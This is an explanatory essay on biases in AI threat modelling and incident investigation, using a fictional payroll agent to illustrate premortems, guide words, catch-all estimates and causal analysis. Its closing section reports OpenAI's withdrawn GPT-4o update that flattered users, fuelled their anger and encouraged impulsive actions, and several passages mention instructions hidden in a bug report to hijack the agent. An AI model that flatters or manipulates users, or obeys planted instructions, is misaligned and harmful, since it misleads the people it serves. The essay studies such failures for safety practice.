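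The same researchers compared several remedies in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010). Giving people the names of categories helped them list more objectives without any loss of quality. So did telling them that their list was missing important items and challenging them to add more. Giving them examples of objectives helped less.

People missed a striking number of their own goals, even though they know these far better than they know how an AI system might fail. The comparison is limited, though, because a person can immediately recognise a forgotten goal, while a payroll engineer who reads "stored state from an earlier task" on a checklist may not know whether it applies.

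Expert approval is weaker evidence than any of these counts. Emmons (2018), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Risk Identification*, used research on bias to write a checklist for aerospace teams, then surveyed experts to validate it. The survey can show that experts find the checklist sensible, but not that it helps teams find more risks.

### Software that suggests harms

Language models can now fill in the categories. AHA!, a system that Buçinca and colleagues described in 2023, combines common kinds of bad AI behaviour with the people an AI system might affect. Each combination becomes a short scenario, which either a language model or paid online workers complete by describing a harm. The process is close to a guide-word exercise, except that the people running it don't have to supply the answers.

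The researchers examined 4,113 harms that AHA! produced for five uses of AI. The workers and the model together gave a more varied set of harms than either did alone. Nine people who work on responsible AI looked at the results and found harms and affected groups they thought they would otherwise have missed.

Farsight, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, is a tool people use while writing prompts for a language model. It shows news stories about related AI incidents and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit. In a study of 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at spotting harms on their own after using it. This is a more demanding test than asking whether they liked the suggestions, but it doesn't show whether they built safer products.

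Both tools focus on harm to people and leave someone else to work out much of how that harm would happen. For the payroll agent, they might suggest that a late payment would hurt low-paid staff most. They would be less likely to reveal that nobody has tested the software with a 53-week year.

A list's length can also be misleading when a model writes it. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that language models repeat themselves when they answer open-ended questions, and that different models often give similar answers. The paper didn't study failure scenarios, but a safety team that asks three models for ideas should probably not treat the results as three independent lists.

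The payroll team could check for this by grouping the suggestions by what starts the failure and which safeguard would stop it. If 45 of 60 scenarios begin with malicious text and the same filter would stop them all, the team has learned much less than it would from 60 distinct scenarios. Asking the model about one step and one guide word at a time would produce more variety than asking for 60 scenarios at once, although some of the results might be nonsense.

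### Scoring risks already on the list

Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, propose a framework of 64 observable factors to reduce bias in AI risk assessment. They haven't tested it and write that it still needs empirical validation in a range of organisations.

Its main purpose is to score risks, not to find them. Instead of guessing how likely a data leak is, an assessor looks at facts such as how sensitive the data is and how often security incidents have happened. As a rule of thumb, each relevant factor adds one point to a starting score of 1. Three factors that would make a leak more damaging, for example, give it an impact of 4 out of 5. Murphy and Matthews then suggest a formula:

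risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

All three inputs run from 1 to 5. If the payroll team gives a leak a likelihood of 3, an impact of 4 and a control effectiveness of 2, the score is 3 × 4 × 0.6 = 7.2. If the team rates its controls at 5, the score is zero, however likely or damaging the leak is. A team that is too confident in its code review could therefore give a whole group of risks a score of zero.

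The framework may still help a team notice what it has missed. It includes a sample list of risks, and questions about vendors or documentation could remind an assessor of a part of the system that the threat model left out. But the team won't score a failure that is on neither its own list nor the sample list.

### Both methods on the payroll agent

The following example is illustrative. The company and the answers are fictional, and no team has tried the exercise.

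The payroll company begins with a premortem. The leader says: "It is next December, and three of our largest customers have left because of the agent." Five people write for ten minutes:

- A security engineer writes that an attacker hid instructions in a bug report, which is already in the threat model.
- A release manager writes that the agent was unavailable on a payday and nobody remembered how to send out a release without it.
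- An accountant writes that the agent applied a new tax rule to current staff but not to people who had left and were still owed money.
- A support worker writes that customers had reported small errors for months, and that the support desk had corrected each one by hand without telling the engineers.
- A programmer writes that the company which trains the model changed it without warning.

The premortem helps mainly by making an uphill change easier, because the leader has already told people to assume a failure. The support worker's answer also shows the benefit of asking someone who doesn't write code, although this worker already knew about the corrections and only had to mention them.

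The opening words could also push people towards dramatic causes, since losing three large customers sounds like the result of a disaster. To rule out such causes, the leader could hold a second round and add that there was no attack, outage or unusual day. In a third round, the leader could ask for one thing the team did and one thing it never got round to doing, to offset the tendency to blame outsiders. Nobody seems to have tested these additions, but they take only a few minutes.

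The team then applies guide words to a single step: "An engineer reads each change and approves it before the agent starts the release."

| Guide word | Failure it suggests | Why the first list might have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent edits a settings file that the review rules don't cover, so nobody reads the change | It is an omission (action effect) |
| More | The agent goes from 10 changes a day to 60, and the engineer starts to skim | There is no unusual event (exceptionality effect) |
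| Part of | The engineer reads the code that the agent added but not the code it removed | It is an omission inside a step that seems to have worked |
| As well as | The release includes another change, which the agent made after the approval | People may take it for granted that the approved version is the one that goes out |
| Late | The engineer approves a correct tax update after the cutoff for payday | The change itself has nothing wrong with it |
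| Other than | The engineer approves the agent's summary without opening the code | It may happen every day, so it no longer looks like a choice |

Most of these failures involve no attacker and no hidden goal, and several could happen on an ordinary day. The guide words are useful here because they prompt the team to consider failures regardless of how likely they are. The team still has to decide which of the six deserve a safeguard, and the simulation heuristic will affect that decision as much as any other.

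The team also can't apply the guide words to a step that nobody has written down. The managers' decision to let the agent start releases doesn't appear in the description of how a change reaches customers, because they made it months ago. If the team adds "managers review the agent's permissions every three months" as a step and applies the word "no" to it, they will immediately notice that the managers have never done this review.

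## Estimating how much the list leaves out

After a premortem and a round of guide words, the payroll team has a longer list of failures but doesn't know how much is still missing. Fault trees often end with a *catch-all branch*, such as "all other causes". People estimating the total risk have to assign this branch a probability, and they tend to set it far too low.

### The car that won't start

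The best-known evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978. They repeat its main results in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

College students looked at a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start and delay a trip by at least a minute. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 such delays came from each branch.

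Two more groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. Their instructions warned that the remaining categories probably didn't cover everything. To account for the missing branches, these students needed to add those branches' shares to the catch-all branch's original share. For the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the total based on the full-tree group's answers was 7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 46.8%, but the students who saw that tree gave the catch-all branch 14.0%.

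| Group | People | Missing branches | Catch-all received | Catch-all should have received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | – |
| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students assigned most of the missing share to the remaining branches. Those who saw the first pruned tree attributed 43.2% of delays to the battery, compared with 26.4% for those who saw the full tree. The right-hand column measures only consistency between groups. It isn't based on repair records, so the full-tree group's 7.8% could also be too low.

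The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. They did somewhat better than that description suggests, moving about 41% of the missing share into the catch-all branch, while students with the same tree moved 16%. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

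A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A threat model with missing branches could therefore make the whole system seem safer.

### Why the catch-all branch gets too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may not think of the missing causes when nothing on the page reminds them (availability). They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count a loose ignition wire under "battery" because no closer branch is left (ambiguity). Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility).

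To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow watched people come up with causes, watched them sort causes into categories, and varied how credible a cover story was. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it wherever the categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the underestimate. People weren't misled by trusting the list too much, so a note warning readers that a threat model is incomplete will probably not help much.

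*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) offers a different explanation. People may start by giving every entry an equal share and then adjust too little towards what they believe. In its simplest form:

judged probability = *w* × (1 ÷ number of entries) + (1 − *w*) × what the person believes

Here *w*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly estimates are pulled toward equal shares. Five studies found this bias. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject well, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

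If this is right, the layout of a list affects the catch-all estimate even when nobody has forgotten anything. With three causes and a catch-all, the equal share is 25%. If the payroll company's security engineer splits one cause into five kinds of attack, the list has eight entries and the equal share falls to 12.5%, although the team has learned nothing about causes outside the list.

But equal shares can't fully explain the car results. Each pruned tree had four entries, so someone who started at 25% and moved part of the way towards 46.8% would have given an answer between the two. All three pruned-tree groups gave the catch-all branch less than 25%, so something else must have lowered their answers. The obvious candidate is that people forgot the missing causes.

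### How unpacking changes a probability

Tversky and Koehler built a general theory around results like these. In *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has some *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

P(A rather than B) = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

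Suppose the failures on the payroll team's list have a combined support of 6 and "something else" has a support of 2. The team will give "something else" a probability of 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. Now someone *unpacks* that entry by rewriting it as "an outdated tax table, a failed database update or something else". If that raises its support to 4, the team will give it a probability of 4 ÷ 10, or 40%, even though the entry still covers the same events.

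Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors, who read about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last 50%. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, and gave gastroenteritis an average of 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

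The descriptions can also affect decisions. Medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache who had been taking steroids for years. When the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four more serious possibilities. Both versions stated that many diagnoses were possible.

Unpacking doesn't always raise a probability estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that typical examples had no effect and unusual ones lowered the estimate. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease". They may have considered the examples instead of the more common diseases that would otherwise have come to mind. A threat modeller who writes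 "other causes, such as a leap-year error" could make the catch-all branch seem less likely than it would with no example.

*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports four experiments with 1,115 people in which varied examples led to higher probability estimates than similar ones. People gave a higher probability to an Italian businessman visiting "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than to his visiting "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". A supplier's update, a missed tax deadline and a badly trained reviewer would therefore probably be better examples for the payroll agent than three kinds of cyberattack.

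### When listing causes inflates the total

An estimate for the catch-all branch can also be too high. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians and asked each to estimate the probability of only one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, so the estimates should total 100%, but they total 164%. Each average was also higher than the frequency in published research.

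The doctors seem to have given extra weight to whichever outcome the question named. Forgetting can't explain the excess, because a doctor asked about the next year still knows that the patient could live longer. When there were only two possible outcomes, the excess disappeared. One group of medical students gave the man a 78% chance of surviving his stay in hospital, and another gave him a 21% chance of dying, for a total of 99%.

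Tetlock and Lebow found something similar among experts judging historical events. When they split the alternatives to what actually happened into specific scenarios, the experts' probabilities could add up to more than 100%.

Imagining or explaining an outcome has a similar effect. In a 1978 study, Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election, and they tended to expect the result they had imagined. The same thing may have happened in the public debate over recombinant DNA. Slovic and colleagues recount that leading researchers in the field drew attention to remote risks from newly created organisms and soon regretted it, because people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

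People who write a threat model are therefore prone to giving too little probability to the failures they leave out, and they may give too much to those they describe in detail. Explaining several different outcomes may reduce the second error. A team can limit both errors by dividing 100 points among all the entries, including the catch-all branch, and judging separately how often any serious failure happens. Rescaling the doctors' figures to add up to 100% would cut the 14% chance of dying in hospital to 8.5%, which would make the figures consistent with one another but not necessarily correct.

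### Comparing two independent lists

A team can try to calculate how much the list leaves out instead of asking people to judge it. One way is *capture-recapture*, which ecologists use to count animals they can't see all at once. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a quarter of the next catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

For failure scenarios, two teams make lists without talking to each other. If the first team found a certain share of all the scenarios, it should also have found about that share of the second team's list. This gives:

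estimated total = (A × B) ÷ overlap

A and B are the lengths of the two lists, and the overlap is the number of scenarios on both. Two lists of 30 with 15 in common would give an estimate of 60.

The formula assumes that finding a scenario is no easier for one team because the other team found it too. That is doubtful if some scenarios come to everyone's mind more easily than others. Suppose the payroll agent could fail in 100 ways. Twenty are easy to think of, such as an attack through a bug report, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each one. The other 80 are hard, such as a test that nobody was asked to write, and each team has a 10% chance of finding each one. On average:

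| | Easy scenarios | Hard scenarios | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Found by each team | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Found by both teams | 12.8 | 0.8 | 13.6 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 80 | about 42 |

The two lists together contain about 34 different scenarios and miss about 66, but an estimate of 42 implies that they miss only 8. The estimate is too low because both teams find the easy scenarios, so their lists overlap heavily, and under the formula, a large overlap implies that the teams have found most of what exists.

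The formula gives the right answers when applied to the easy and hard scenarios separately. But the teams would have to know which scenarios were hard, including those neither had found. The hard scenarios also overlap so little that there is about a 45% chance the teams would have none in common, and the formula would then divide by zero.

The estimate can also be too high. Suppose half of the 100 scenarios are about security and half are about payroll rules. A team of security engineers finds 50% of the first half and 10% of the second, and a team of accountants does the reverse. Each team finds 30 scenarios, with about 5 in common, so the estimate is 180. Mixing specialists this way helps find failures but makes this formula overestimate the total.

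Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document. In 2000, Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared such estimates with the actual numbers of defects. With too few inspectors, none of the models was accurate enough, and the estimates could be substantially too low. They recommended a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Failure scenarios are probably harder to estimate this way, because inspectors can point to the same line of code, but two teams may disagree about whether "the reviewer was careless" and "the reviewer had 60 changes to read" are one scenario or two.

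A payroll team could still learn from the exercise, because a small overlap between similar teams' lists is good evidence that the lists are far from complete. Finding a large overlap is much weaker evidence that they are nearly complete.

### Missing scenarios in AI risk models

Some researchers now try to put numbers on the risks from advanced AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, review this work and draw on a workshop with 22 experts. One method they describe, by Murray and colleagues, sorts risks by attacker, target and type of attack, then picks representative scenarios to model. For each scenario, experts estimate how often someone tries, how likely the attempt is to succeed and how much harm would follow. Put simply:

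expected yearly harm = sum over scenarios of (attempts per year × chance of success × harm)

Suppose the payroll company models two scenarios. In the first, attackers try to plant instructions 20 times a year, and each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and causing $2 million of harm, for an expected loss of $400,000 a year. In the second, the agent handles 4 tax changes a year, each with a 5% chance of an error that costs $500,000, for an expected loss of $100,000 a year. The total is $500,000 a year. If nobody thought of rounding errors in overtime pay, the total leaves out the harm they cause.

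Murray and colleagues' method also produces a range around its estimate by running many simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers. This range reflects uncertainty only about the scenarios in the model, so even a wide range doesn't make up for a missing scenario, which still counts as zero.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can help a company identify the main dangers or compare safeguards, but it can't show that a risk is below an acceptable limit. They also point out that nobody has an objective test for whether a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, which has established lists of attack methods, and loss of control over an AI system has no historical cases.

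These estimates may not be lower bounds. They would be if the experts judged the modelled scenarios accurately, but the experts may overestimate each one after working through it step by step, as the doctors did with the outcome they were asked about. The total could then be too high or too low, because nobody knows whether the overestimates are larger than the probability of the omitted scenarios.

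A missing scenario can outweigh all the scenarios a model includes. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. If an analyst had given each system a 1% chance of failing and treated the five as independent, the estimated chance of losing them all would have been one in ten billion. If such a fire had a one in ten thousand chance of happening, leaving it out would have made the estimate a million times too low.

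Most current AI risk models assume independence too, according to Jackson and colleagues, but a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

Assessors can instead search for hazards systematically, without choosing scenarios first. In a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, they go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of different fields, what it has access to, and the areas of life it could affect. These categories resemble the guide words in HAZOP and have the same weakness, which is that assessors can't examine a category the framework lacks.

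Workshop participants also favoured building several models and comparing them. Agreement between models is reassuring if they could have gone wrong in different ways. If they all began with the same few well-known scenarios, their agreement is weak evidence, like the large overlap between the two payroll teams.

### Reserving probability for the unknown

People who plan searches for lost hikers and hunters already estimate the probability that the person is somewhere they don't plan to look. They divide the search area into segments, give each segment a probability, and set some aside for everywhere else, which they call the "rest of the world". Each time searchers cover a segment and find nobody, the planners recalculate, and the probability for the rest of the world goes up.

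The starting figure makes a big difference. Suppose each search of the whole area has a 50% chance of finding the person if they are there. Planners who start with 20% for the rest of the world will reach 50% after two failed searches, because 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5. Planners who start with 5% won't reach 50% until the fifth. Hill (2012) writes in *Cognition in the woods* that the most common reason searches take too long is that the person has left the search area and the planners were slow to extend it.

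Hill also tested whether unpacking would help. Thirty-two men with experience of planning searches studied a map of an area where a deer hunter had gone missing. Half of them considered five specific routes by which he could have left the area, and the average probability they gave to the rest of the world rose from 19% to 22%. The other half considered five segments inside the area, and their average fell from 16% to 14%. The difference between the groups was unlikely to be chance, but only 11 of the 32 planners raised their probability for the possibility they had just unpacked. Listing examples under a catch-all branch may therefore change experienced people's estimates less than the results with doctors suggest.

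The payroll team can reserve probability in the same way. If it expects 4 serious incidents a year from the failures on its list and thinks that 20% of all serious incidents will come from failures not on the list, it should plan for 4 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 5. If it thinks the share is 50%, it should plan for 8. Leaving the share out has the same effect as setting it to zero. The share is still a judgment, with all the problems found in the car experiment, but stating it lets readers challenge it.

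The team could also test its own judgment by adapting the car experiment, showing half of its engineers the full fault tree and the other half a version without two of the branches. If the second group gives the catch-all branch barely more than the first group does, the team has good reason to distrust its 20%. Nobody seems to have tried this as a way of correcting an estimate.

### Checking old lists against later incidents

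The team can get firmer evidence from incidents by dating its list, leaving that version unchanged, and recording whether each later incident was on it. Suppose the team starts with a guess that 10% of incidents will be unlisted, and gives that guess as much weight as 10 past incidents, 1 of them unlisted. Over the next year it has 12 incidents, and 3 are not on the list. The new estimate is (1 + 3) ÷ (10 + 12), or about 18%.

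The estimate depends on what counts as a match between an incident and an entry on the list. Almost any incident could fit "the agent makes a mistake", so an entry should count only if it names roughly the right cause and the safeguard that failed. Someone who didn't help write the list should judge the matches, because its writers will be tempted to see their own scenarios in whatever happened.

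Checking a model against past events is harder for the AI industry as a whole. Jackson and colleagues note that insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and there are few good records of near misses. Incident reports often don't show what the AI system contributed, and sources can disagree widely about how much damage was done.

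Even a good record of failures mostly covers common, minor ones. A payroll company might see a dozen wrong payments in a year and learn a lot about which kinds its list leaves out. But it could go ten years without the failure that would bankrupt it, whether or not that failure is on the list.

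## Explaining an incident or a near miss

Comparing a list of failures with later incidents only works if someone has established why each incident happened, and investigators have a lot of choice in what they name as the cause. For the payroll agent's double payment, an investigator could point to the usual reviewer's holiday, the colleague's approval late on a Friday, the missing test or the old decision to let the agent start releases.

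The mutability patterns predict that people will focus on the approval and the holiday when they explain the incident, and that they will propose an extra check as the remedy. Hospitals and airlines have investigated incidents for decades, so some of the evidence here comes from real reports rather than stories told to students.

### Fixing the timeline

In October 2010, surgeons at a Swedish university hospital replaced a patient's heart valve, and she spent four days recovering in intensive care. One evening the unit ran short of beds, so the doctors moved her to the cardiology intensive care unit for the night. Swedish hospitals call someone in this position a satellite patient. The new unit's nurses looked after her while the old unit's doctors remained responsible for her. During the night a nurse found her lifeless.

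The hospital, the health regulator and the national accident investigation authority each investigated the death. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017) compared the reports in *One event, three investigations*, hoping that three bodies with different duties would give three perspectives. The hospital took 4 months and wrote 14 pages, while the authority took 33 months and wrote 81. These two reports each named four causal factors, and all eight came from the roughly six hours between the transfer and the death. Those hours made up roughly 2.5% of the authority's timeline, which covered about ten days, but took up three and a half of the four and a half pages describing the event.

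The agreement is less striking than it looks, because the investigations weren't independent. The regulator's job was mainly to review the hospital's work, and Wrigstad and colleagues acknowledge that the hospital's report may have framed the later ones. Some of the eight "late" causes were also probably older conditions, which they dated by when the effects occurred. For example, they counted the lack of a formal routine for satellite patients as "very close" to the death because it mattered on the night of the transfer, but the hospital had presumably lacked one for some time.

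A payroll investigator could avoid this ambiguity by recording both the date each fact became true and the date it mattered. For the Friday approval, the two dates are the same. The gap in the tests mattered on Friday but may be three years old. If every fact became true in the last week, the timeline probably starts too late.

### Asking what would have prevented it

Once the timeline is ready, the obvious question is what would have prevented the incident. *Choosing remedies after accidents* (Morris, Moore and Sim, 1999) tested whether the answer affects what people decide to fix. In the study's story, a redesigned assembly line in a lawn mower factory delivers mowers unevenly, and experienced workers keep up by "reaching up the line" for the next one. One of these workers, Paul, loses his balance and knocks a mower onto some delicate instruments, which stops production for more than three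 hours.

When 54 students carefully compared the possible remedies, they rated changing the work environment as more effective than changing the workers, on average 5.51 versus 3.31 on a seven-point scale. Only 13% rated changing the workers higher.

Another 58 management students first completed the sentence "If only ... this accident would not have happened". Almost half (47%) changed Paul's action. Of these, 56% then recommended a remedy aimed at the workers, such as a workshop, compared with 13% of the students who changed the assembly line instead. In a similar test with 93 museum visitors, the corresponding figures were 49% and 21%.

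Someone who already blamed Paul would probably give both answers, so these figures don't show that the thought produced the remedy. To test whether it did, Morris and colleagues randomly assigned 62 students to complete "If only the worker...", to complete "If only the assembly line...", or to go straight to the remedies. In the first group, 24% preferred changing the workers, compared with 9% in the second and 12% in the third. Considering a remedy first had no effect on which "if only" thought another 73 students endorsed.

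The effect is modest. Each group had about 20 students, so 24% is only about five people, and most of those who thought about the worker still preferred to redesign the line. Ratings from students who had no sentence to complete did not differ reliably from those of either other group.

The experiment also suggests a simple remedy, which is to choose the subjects of the "if only" sentences in advance. The payroll team could complete "If only the tests...", "If only the release system..." and "If only the managers..." before anyone mentions the colleague who approved the change. Nobody seems to have tried this with a team investigating a real incident.

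An event can be easy to imagine going differently without being the main cause of the outcome. When an intoxicated driver crashes into someone, for example, it is easy to imagine the victim taking another route, but the route is not the main cause of the crash. *Counterfactual Thinking and Ascriptions of Cause and Preventability* (Mandel and Lehman, 1996) reports three studies in which people's counterfactuals overlapped mainly with their thoughts about how to prevent the outcome.

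To find a cause that generally goes along with payment errors, an investigator can compare this release with others. Suppose the payroll agent has made 205 releases, and four of them contained a payment error:

| Releases | Number | With an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reviewer on holiday | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Usual reviewer at work | 185 | 3 | 1.6% |
| Payment type with no test | 5 | 3 | 60% |
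| Payment type with a test | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |

The reviewer's holiday is the easiest detail to imagine changing, and changing it might have prevented this error. But three of the four errors happened with the usual reviewer at work, and three involved a payment type with no test. An investigator who looks only at the double payment can't see this. Morris and colleagues note that analysts of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident similarly revised their first diagnosis once they compared the accident with earlier related incidents.

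Some safety researchers would keep counterfactuals out of investigations. In a talk published by the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs, Johan Bergström, who also worked on the Swedish hospital study, lists counterfactual reasoning as one of three traps for investigators. One of his examples, the official report on the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco, focused heavily on the pilots' performance. A statement that a crew should have done something else describes a flight that never took place, and it doesn't explain why the crew's actions made sense to them at the time.

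Other evidence suggests that the danger is smaller than this warning implies. In three experiments, Mandel (2003) asked some people what a character could have done to change an outcome, and others what the character had done that led to it. The two questions had much the same effect on judgments of cause. Both focused on one person, and that focus may be more of a problem than counterfactual thinking. A master's thesis on accident reports by van Rooij (2024) also suggests that counterfactual statements may affect readers in aviation less than expected.

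### Deciding where to stop

Every cause has earlier causes. The payroll company paid people twice because a reviewer missed an error. The reviewer missed it because he didn't know that part of the code. He was reviewing it because nobody had planned for the holiday, and nobody had planned for it because the managers thought of review as one person's job. An investigation could reasonably end at any of these points.

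Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, call the choice of stopping point arbitrary. They argue that it depends largely on what investigators already assume about how accidents happen. Other researchers have summed up this idea as "what you look for is what you find".

In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) examined how far 300 Australian health investigations from 2022 and 2023 had looked for causes. They assigned each contributing factor to one or more levels of the health system, making 1,458 classifications. Of these, 47% concerned people, 23% tools and technology, 19% the organisation, and only 2% factors outside the organisation, such as government budgets. In 32 of the reports, every factor concerned people, although, according to the reports, almost all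 300 investigations took a systems approach.

The category behind the 47% includes the patient's own medical condition and communication within teams, so the figure doesn't measure blame. It is also an imperfect measure of mutability. Bowditch and colleagues point out that investigators often rely on staff interviews and paperwork, which mostly record what people did. The typical report named only two factors, whereas studies in which human-factors specialists analysed aviation incidents found 15 or 16.

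Investigators also have practical reasons to stop early. In interviews, 22 Swedish accident investigators from several industries said many investigations stop at "preventable causes", those with a workable remedy. Most of the pressures they described came from the organisations around them, not from faulty thinking. For example, the Swedish accident authority can legally address its recommendations only to regulators, and a hospital can't increase the national supply of intensive care beds.

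This is a sensible way to choose what to fix, but it can leave the record of causes incomplete. If the payroll company's engineers can't change the managers' decision about releases, they may leave it out of the report. The managers, who could change it, then never read that it contributed. The engineers could instead record why they stopped at each point, for example "we have no authority over this" or "we found no evidence about this".

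### Choosing remedies

In *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023) collected 4,579 recommendations from hospitals' own investigations. More than a quarter (1,257) were for training, and another 676 were for a new procedure, policy or memorandum. Only 14 were for simplifying a process, and only 9 for reducing distractions.

The prediction that investigators add a check is therefore only partly right. Audits, checklists and double checks together made up 266 of the recommendations, about 6%. Hospitals added a lesson or a rule much more often. They did strongly favour adding things over removing them. Only 24 recommendations, about 0.5%, were to remove look-alike items, simplify processes or reduce distractions. The true share of these could be higher, because 500 recommendations were for an unspecified "change of process or routine" and 656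 were too vague to classify.

Kahneman and Tversky's readers changed what had gone wrong in one story, but a hospital has to prevent the next incident, which will involve different staff. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) describes how undoing a past incident can get confused with preventing the next one. When investigators in Hong Kong's public hospitals traced an incident to staff behaviour, they generally recommended discussing it at a meeting, re-educating the people involved or holding one-off training. In one report, on a patient who received the wrong dose of an antibiotic, investigators blamed unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. They recommended sharing the incident with staff but did not explain what had been unclear.

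Researchers usually call such remedies weak. In the Australian reports, 43% of the recommendations were weak, 51% medium and 6% strong. A strong one might be a software change that prevents unauthorised alterations. But the ranking used for these ratings has little evidence behind it in health care. Lea and colleagues found no study with comprehensive data on whether incidents happened again, so nobody can tell from these figures how much better the strong remedies work.

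The payroll company would probably think first of adding a second reviewer on Fridays. It could also remove the agent's permission to release changes to payment code. That would have stopped the double payment no matter who was on holiday, but it would slow down urgent corrections.

### Insiders and outsiders

The engineers who handled the release and the outsiders who read about it may imagine different ways it could have gone better. In the envelope experiments, people who had failed imagined changes to the problem they faced, while readers imagined the character making a different choice. So the colleague who approved the payroll change might wish he had had better tests or more time, while an outside reviewer might wish the colleague had refused to approve it.

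Pilots don't fully follow this pattern. Morris and Moore studied reports that pilots had filed with NASA after dangerous incidents. Byrne gives the example of a pilot who thought he would not have tried to land if he had understood the air traffic controller correctly. Pilots who had such thoughts also formed specific plans to avoid a repeat. They often thought about how things could have been worse as well, but according to Morris and colleagues, only thoughts about how things could have been better helped them learn.

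Pilots drew fewer of these lessons when they were accountable to their superiors. The same thing happened when students flew a simulator. Someone who expects to be judged has a reason to avoid thinking, or at least writing, "if only I had...". "Learning" here means drawing lessons, which may not have led to fewer incidents.

A counterfactual is most useful to someone who can act on it. Thinking about their own actions helped pilots, who can change how they listen to a controller. In the factory, thinking about Paul's actions led to poor remedies, when the manager could change the assembly line. The payroll colleague could learn to refuse unfamiliar changes on a Friday, but the company would still need to write the missing test.

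Outsiders' judgments of an accident also depend on whether the circumstances were unusual. *A Tale of 2 Curries* reports two studies in which people thought those responsible for an accident had been more negligent when exceptional circumstances came before it. People in the same studies also awarded the victim more compensation in those cases, but Kutscher and Feldman later failed to reproduce that result with a different story, so the negligence finding needs a replication.

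For automated systems, the unusual feature may be the automation itself. When people consider a crash in which a self-driving car was not at fault, they notice that the person inside wasn't in control. They imagine that person driving, assume the person would have avoided the crash, and conclude that the technology kept that from happening. The car's manufacturer could face claims over a crash that another driver caused. Similarly, if an AI agent submitted a correct payroll file and the bank processed it twice, customers might say that a human clerk would have noticed, and blame the agent.

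But people don't always blame the machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2019) described cars that had killed a pedestrian while under the shared control of two drivers. Each driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine, but when both did, they blamed the human more. Investigators of the double payment, where the agent wrote a faulty change and a person approved it, might therefore blame the person too much.

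### A withdrawn version of ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two explanations, first *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then, on 2 May 2025, the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

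The table sorts the main causes the company gave. "Early" means during training or the design of the tests, and "late" means at the final decision to launch. The classifications are judgments, and another reader might change several of them.

| Cause given by OpenAI | Action or omission | Early or late | Routine or exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training used a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check | Action | Early | Exceptional |
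| The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone | Action | Early | Probably routine |
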